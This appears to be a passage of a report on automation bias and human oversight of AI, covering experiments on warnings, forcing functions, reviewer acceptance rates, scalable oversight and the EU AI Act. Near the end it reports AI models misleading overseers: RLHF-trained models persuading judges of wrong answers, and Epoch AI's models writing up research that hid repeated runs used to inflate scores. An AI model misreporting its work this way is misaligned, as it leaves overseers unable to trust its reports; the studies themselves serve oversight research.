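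Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check citations, whereas few readers of a consultant's report or a company memo will look up its footnotes. Courts may therefore catch a larger share of AI errors than other workplaces do, which makes the prominence of legal cases in the public record weak evidence that lawyers are unusually careless.

Lawyers may also say different things to a judge who can punish them than they say elsewhere. A Hawaii lawyer whom a court had sanctioned $100 told the court that they had hired another lawyer to draft the brief and had failed to ensure that every citation was accurate. The lawyer later told 404 Media that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it is a problem only for those who get caught. The two statements are compatible, but their emphasis differs considerably.

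In the *Leiske* order, Will asked for some evidence from before the challenge: who had entered the prompts and when, how the AI's output had reached the brief, and what instructions the paralegals had received. Chat logs and saved drafts could show whether a lawyer had opened a case before vouching for it. They could also rule out some of the reasons he gave later, though they would not show what he thought when he read the case.

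## Tested ways to keep people from defending wrong answers

One way to keep people from defending an AI's errors is to stop them from accepting wrong answers in the first place. The other is to make an accepted answer easier to give up. Nearly all the experiments with AI concern the first, and the evidence on the second comes mainly from studies of business decisions.

### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

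One way to keep an AI's answer from swaying people is to ask for their own answer first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated court cases. In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI gave the verdict that fitted the statements in the first two cases and the opposite verdict in the third. About half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict, and the rest judged it afterwards.

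In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong verdict. This gap shows how much harm the verdict did, but not that judging first protects people, because the more accurate group had not yet seen it. Once they saw it and could confirm or change their answer, only 43.2% were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. At least 17 of the 49 people who were right at first gave up their answer.

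Most of the people who went wrong did not adopt the AI's verdict. Only 25 of the 150 ended up agreeing with it, while 67 chose "medium". The wrong advice mainly made people unsure about a case where the evidence was fairly clear.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Again, people who judged first were more accurate until they saw the AI's wrong verdicts. After that, 31.3% of them got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. Agudo and colleagues also describe a more encouraging 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who asked people to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. People predicted most accurately when they answered both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate.

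Answering first could also backfire, because people may defend their own first answer instead of the AI's. In an experiment described earlier, people whose first answer was wrong switched to an AI's correct suggestion only about half the time.

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a reviewer in 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 cases, only the AI will be right in 270 and only the reviewer in 70. If answering first makes her keep her own answer in another 10% of these disagreements, she will gain 7 right answers and lose 27. Keeping her own answer more often helps only if she is more accurate than the AI, or if she does it mainly when she is right.

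### Warnings about AI error

A warning about AI errors can be as short as one sentence on the screen. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 pictures and got ten wrong, all with the same 60:40 mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

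| Experiment | What participants learned about the AI | Errors on the misleading type of picture, AI on | Errors on the same type, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
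| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, with 175 students, the "20% wrong" message reduced errors compared with no message, though the difference was reliable only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The "80% correct" message did not reliably reduce errors. The two messages also did not reliably differ from each other, so the experiment is weak evidence that the wording matters. Neither message made people noticeably worse at classifying the other pictures.

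The general warning worked in the second experiment (198 people), but in the third (243 people) it had little effect while the AI was on. People without the AI made far fewer mistakes on the misleading pictures than either group that had it.

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, once the AI was off, only the unwarned group did reliably worse than people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably when compared directly.

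In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors in its suggestions. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. People can know roughly how often an AI fails and still miss a particular failure. Some also kept making the AI's mistake once they were working without it, when they could no longer say they were following its advice.

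In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they covered. In one study, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. The notices described earlier, which warned writers about AI's effect on their opinions, were also ineffective. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Users who read "This tool often misreads dates in scanned forms" know what to check, which they can't learn from a warning that applies equally to every answer.

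In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose job applicants with an AI system's help. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. Kupfer and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people practised with a system that made mistakes and later relied on it less. Such practice takes longer than reading a warning and may cause algorithm aversion.

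### Holding people accountable

Managers can also tell people that they will be accountable for their decisions. In a flight simulation study published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability give people a reason to check the automation's output, which they may lack if they are accountable mainly for speed.

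Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. In the experiment on job applicants, telling people that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more. Kupfer and colleagues distinguish responsibility, the duty to carry out a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. Reminding people of their responsibility may do little if nobody will ask them to explain their decision.

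Accountability can also make decisions worse when people try to anticipate what a third party would prefer, as Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. An accountant who expects an auditor to favour the software's figure may keep it for that reason. Accountability works best when people learn of it before they form a view.

### Making people stop and think

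A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes users think before they can proceed, such as by delaying the AI's answer or asking for the user's own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several by asking people to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people tended to trust and like them less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

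Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites five studies of 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, if an AI draws its suggested route through a maze, a user can quickly see whether it crosses a wall, but checking a paragraph that defends a diagnosis may take as much medical knowledge as checking the diagnosis itself.

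Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on longer pieces of work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and planted an error in the plan for three of them. Before giving feedback, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

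According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who answered them missed fewer errors than people who answered the what-if questions, but no group that answered questions differed reliably from the group that had none. The questions did not detectably increase the workload. People found the combination of both kinds most helpful, but it did not reliably improve their reviews.

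A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the results harder to interpret. It reverses the unadjusted accuracy ranking of the four groups, and it shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, whereas the unadjusted figures show them doing worse. One possible explanation is that right and wrong answers were accidentally swapped in the analysis. If they were, the analysis would support using the questions about assumptions, but otherwise it would count against using them.

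### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

Forcing everyone to slow down wastes the time of people who are already sceptical. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore intervened only when people trusted the AI a great deal or very little. Doctors diagnosed 30 patients from their symptoms, and other participants answered 30 science questions. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

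When doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. All of the doctors had given their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so answering first does not by itself prevent either mistake.

When people's trust in the AI was above 8, they accepted 10–23% fewer wrong answers if the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong, such as another illness that could explain the symptoms. A ten-second pause also helped people answering science questions. When trust was below 5, reasons in favour of the AI's answer made people less likely to reject correct advice, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. Showing the counter-arguments every time worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

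Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. When people's trust was high, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. But the comparison covers only moments of high trust, and the interventions may have changed whose trust was high. For example, if the counter-arguments made careless users less trusting, those who still trusted the AI would have been more careful to begin with.

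The method also relies on people reporting their trust after every answer. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier answers, but none reliably detected when it was very high or very low. Participants also learned the correct answer within moments, which rarely happens at work, so they had little time to build on an error or become attached to it.

### Making an accepted answer easier to give up

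None of these experiments tested whether people who had accepted a wrong answer would drop it more readily when someone challenged it. The closest evidence comes from research on failing investments. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several ways to make people less committed to them. Three of the more effective ones were setting a minimum target in advance, making failure less threatening, and judging people by how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out.

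A target set in advance works as a stopping rule. The programmer in the earlier example broke even after ten failed prompts. If she writes "stop after ten" before she starts, she doesn't have to decide whether to continue when she is tired and wants the last hour to have been worthwhile. She can still ignore the rule, so it may work better if a colleague knows about it. The number also has to suit the task, since a limit of three would make her stop while more prompts were still worth trying.

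Another option is to give the decision to someone else. In 1997, William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin reported that commitment to a failing product was lower when managers had agreed to a stopping rule beforehand or when a new person took over the decision. But attempts to repeat Staw's experiment had mixed results, so a new reviewer may not always help.

Sharing the original decision with a second person may not reduce automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to it as people working alone. Agudo and colleagues propose that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee settle any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement, and it would miss cases in which the first person and the AI make the same mistake.

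Some organisations bring in a second person only when someone disagrees with the machine. In Catalonia, prison officials use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. An official who wants to change its estimate needs another person's approval, which makes disagreeing more trouble than agreeing. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The approval rule may not be why officials disagree so rarely, since they may not know how often the program is wrong. To find out whether the rule is the reason, a prison service could also send a random sample of accepted estimates to a second official.

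Lowering the penalty for admitting a mistake should help people who know they are wrong. Suppose a lawyer expects a $500 fine if she admits to a false citation and a $5,000 fine if she defends it and the judge finds out. Defending it is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If the fine for admitting it were $2,500, defending it would be cheaper at any chance below 50%. Some courts have been lenient towards lawyers who promptly admitted AI errors.

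The calculation does not apply to someone who sincerely believes her reasons. A smaller penalty might still make her more willing to look at the evidence, as Simonson and Staw's result on less threatening failures suggests. But if mistakes carry no penalty, people have less reason to check an AI's answer. An employer could keep the penalty for skipping a required check and add no penalty for reporting an error that got through.

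## What the findings mean for human oversight of AI

The measures that researchers have tested protect people only partly from an AI's wrong answers. Many plans for using AI safely still count on human oversight, meaning any arrangement that gives a person the job of checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. These plans usually make four assumptions:

- The reviewer judges the work independently of the AI's answer.
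- The reviewer's approval is evidence that the work is correct.
- The reasons a reviewer gives show why she approved the work.
- People correct the errors they discover.

All four hold in some workplaces and fail in others, and the evidence against some of them is stronger than against the rest.

### Judging independently of the AI's answer

Independent judgement is hardest when the AI knows more than the person checking it. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for methods that let people judge such systems anyway. In one method, called debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

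Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple methods on people who knew that the AI was usually right. In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They estimated how likely each answer was, questioned an OpenAI assistant, and then estimated again. They could not search the web. The researchers told them that the assistant was right most of the time but gave no figure. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

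Half the participants also saw the assistant's arguments for both answers before they began their own questioning.

| Who answered | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the assistant | 55% |
| People afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The assistant alone | 75% |

Talking to the assistant helped, but people would have done slightly better by copying its answer every time. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the assistant's original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started out 50% confident in the answer would have ended at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

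Reading both arguments reduced the influence of the assistant's answer and made people more accurate when it was wrong, though this benefit came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Overall accuracy did not reliably improve. The probabilities people stated were slightly less accurate, probably because the assistant was usually right and doubting it usually made their estimates worse.

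People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the assistant's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of those 72, the assistant gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose false account was consistent.

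People in the second study had more time, better pay and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, gave a second estimate, searched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions, generated by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

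People given the list of suggested research questions got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. After about 16 hours of searching per person, neither group was more accurate than if it had accepted every answer. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help, which may be why the list did not improve accuracy.

People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people in a later wave, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. For example, an answer about an operation might describe the anatomy correctly but recommend the wrong procedure.

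The searches were of some use, since people moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. Confirmation bias may not explain all of the misplaced confidence, because the web may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Researchers could test this by comparing how well people do on those 12 questions with and without seeing GPT-4's answer first.

Ten people in the study searched without any AI answer, and they scored 73% on average. Two of them, with about 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Scores among the 106 were bunched much more tightly around 74%. If most people mostly went along with GPT-4, that would produce this pattern by helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones, but ten people are too few to establish this.

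Earlier results had looked more hopeful. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question an AI did better than the AI alone or people alone, both on exam questions that test factual knowledge and on reading comprehension. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On the factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent 4.5 messages on average, and those who reached the wrong one had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. Reading comprehension showed no such difference.

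Harder questions may take longer to discuss, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the AI did harm. But it fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and deferring to the AI when you don't. Suppose an AI gets 75 of 100 two-choice questions right, and a user knows 30 of the answers for certain. Alone, she would get those 30 right plus about half of the other 70 by guessing, or 65. If the AI is equally accurate on the questions she knows and those she doesn't, answering the 30 herself and copying the rest gives her 30 + 0.75 × 70, or about 83. That is more than she or the AI would get alone, even if she catches no AI errors on the questions she couldn't answer. Her advantage over the AI disappears if a better AI correctly answers every question she can.

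Hiding the AI's answer from a reviewer may not make her judgment independent, because she may guess the answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone whose job is to find out whether a powerful model's claim to share human goals is true. She knows what the model's answer will be, has seen the model be right about most other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true.

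### What an approval is worth

The value of a reviewer's approval depends on how much more often she accepts right answers than wrong ones. In the puzzle experiments, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. If reviewers did the same with 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would approve about 834 of the 900 right answers and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Of the 914 approved answers, 91.3% would be right, only slightly more than the 90% without review.

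| Reviewer | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Chance the answer is right after approval | Chance the answer is right after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle solvers | 92.7% | 79.8% | 91.3% | 76% |
| People who questioned the assistant about law, medicine and Lojban | about 82% | about 62% | 92% | 81% |
| A careful reviewer (invented figures) | 95% | 10% | 98.8% | 33% |

The second row applies the same method to the first study by Recchia and colleagues, counting people as accepting the assistant's original answer if they ended up agreeing with it. In both rows based on real people, most of the answers that reviewers rejected would be right. Even if reviewers like the puzzle solvers made their mistakes independently, it would take about sixteen approvals to raise the chance that an answer is right from 90% to 99%.

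Trained reviewers may do much better than this, partly because the puzzles' wrong answers were unusually tempting. Someone whose job is to find errors also approaches an answer differently from someone who asked for help. The pathologists' rate of harmful errors, about one in ten, is close to the figure in the last row. But the physicians answering dermatology questions gave up more than a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, so training does not guarantee a similar result.

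An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing known errors into their work and counting how many they approve. Without that number, the fact that a human approved every output is weak evidence of how many outputs are right.

Developers also use human approval to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Wu studied. If people approve convincing errors, this training rewards the model for making them. At the puzzle solvers' acceptance rates, people would approve 91.4% of the answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Approval would rise to 92.7% if training made every answer right, but also if the AI stayed just as inaccurate and its wrong answers became as convincing as its right ones. A developer who looked only at approval could not tell which had happened.

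Jiaxin Wen and colleagues observed something similar in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers about a long passage or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The researchers had not intended to train the model to mislead anyone.

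The people in that study were short of time, and the models were far weaker than those of late 2026. Developers now also train models for mathematics and programming on problems whose answers a computer can check, so this training depends less on human approval. But a related result suggests that more capable models could make the problem worse. Recchia and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Akbir Khan and others in which a single AI argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. As the AI became stronger, judges agreed with it more often and became less accurate.

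### Whether the reasons explain the approval

Organisations that record human review often keep the reviewer's comments, and an auditor may later read them as the reasons the reviewer approved the work. A comment such as "clear and well supported" fits almost any document, including one the reviewer barely read. "I recalculated the total in row nine and got the same figure" is better evidence, because the auditor can repeat the calculation and the reviewer could have got a different result.

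Besides collecting comments, Recchia and colleagues had the freelancers record their screens while they searched, and asked them to adjust their stated probability as soon as something made them substantially more or less sure. Such recordings link a change of mind to the page the person had just read. They can't show how fairly the person weighed that page, which is where the research on failing investments found the bias.

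The researchers also tried to teach AI models to work like good reviewers. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 72 recorded searches by the two best performers, but it was no more accurate than when asked the question directly. In the first study, they had a model imitate each participant's way of questioning the assistant. The best result came from imitating one participant, which raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think that this person's long exchanges mainly gave the model more steps in which to reconsider.

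A record of what a good reviewer did may therefore leave out what made her good. But the failure could also have happened because GPT-4o only simulated searches in the style of the recordings, so it never saw the evidence a real search would have found.

### Correcting what people find

The evidence is mixed on whether people correct errors they know about. Many students in the investment experiments moved their money sensibly after bad news, but a lawyer in Delaware removed the false quotation marks from a brief and kept the false claims.

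OpenAI's handling of errors in its mathematical results is a more encouraging case. On 6 October 2026 it released results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts that day and more later in the month, and listed the changes in a public history.

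This correction was easier than most because a wrong sign is hard to dispute for long, and withdrawing three manuscripts from a large release is a much smaller loss than withdrawing the only one. An analyst who finds an error in her only report for a client, after the client has acted on it, is in a much worse position.

Finding one error should also make people suspect that there are more. The puzzle solvers rejected about one wrong answer in five. If a team's reviewers do no better, each error they catch suggests that they have approved about four more. Correcting only the error they found would leave most of the errors in place, even if everyone involved had behaved honestly.

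### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

Knowing that an AI makes errors may do little to stop people from following them. In one of the experiments on warnings, people estimated the AI's error rate fairly accurately and still followed many of its errors. The power to override an output is also of little use to someone who doesn't realise that the output is wrong.

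The article is stricter about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This would be a real safeguard if the second person did not know what the first had decided. But the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities, so it might not protect someone like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false match.

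As adopted, the Act applied Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already subject to safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act also exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, so Article 14 is unlikely to govern how AI companies check their own experiments.

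### When AI companies review AI-run research

Researchers at these companies increasingly review work done by AI systems they depend on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI notes that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may not account for the whole rise.

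More than half of those tasks still failed, and there was a lot of work to check. Each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of about 46 hours a day. A researcher who spent two hours a day on review would have less than three minutes for each hour of agent time. Agents may spend some of that time waiting for experiments to finish, which would leave less to review, but it is still hard to see how anyone could read all of their work closely.

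In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. People who need a tool that much have a reason to think well of its work, though they also see more of its failures than anyone else.

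One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code for about five months, according to The Decoder. Someone who stops writing code may gradually get worse at judging it. In a survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that the company's Mythos Preview model had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thought the true figure was a little lower and cited research in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them.

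Some of the measurements also depend on the systems they measure. Anthropic relies partly on ratings from its model Claude to estimate how much of its AI research Claude leads. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, wrote a note on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers. He disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had. Readers can therefore decide how much to trust the result, but few people who have Claude check their work are likely to mention it.

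*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that shows what a reviewer may face. Epoch AI gave each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

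The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If such a method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the best of ten runs will average about 53. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out, although the models' own transcripts described them as a way to get inflated scores. Both write-ups also presented methods that did little, or that already existed, as new.

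Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a reviewer who checked each sentence might have found nothing to correct. The researchers discovered the problem by examining the results and reading the transcripts, which takes much longer than reading a summary. They conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of using it.

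### Checks that depend less on a reviewer's judgement

Computers can check some kinds of work without a person judging whether it looks right. OpenAI released formal versions of many of its October proofs, in which a program can verify every step. A persuasive explanation or the model's track record doesn't affect the proof checker's result. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that usually requires reading a few definitions and one theorem instead of a long proof.

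Software tests offer weaker protection, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought of. A single score protects even less, as the repeated training runs show. Someone other than the author can easily fix this by running the finished method several more times and reporting the average. Anthropic also has Claude review proposed changes to its code. An automated reviewer doesn't tire, but it may overlook mistakes in code that the same model wrote.

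A separate human reviewer can help even if she is less accurate than the AI, as long as she works out her own answer without seeing the AI's. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of two-choice questions, she is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 63% of questions and both wrong on 3%, so when they agree, the chance that they are right is 63/66, or about 95%. When a puzzle solver who had already seen the AI's answer approved it, the chance that it was right rose only to 91.3%.

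A reviewer who works independently has to do the whole task again. Her independence is also imperfect, because questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. As with the prison estimates in Catalonia, an organisation could limit the time this takes by giving a second person only a random sample of approved work, which would show roughly how many errors the ordinary reviewers were letting through.

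Reviewers from outside a company have less of their own work to defend. METR (2026), which Anthropic gave unpublished material, examined the company's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its original review, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. This is different from finding that the risk was high, and a reviewer who had helped to write the report might have found it harder to make that distinction.
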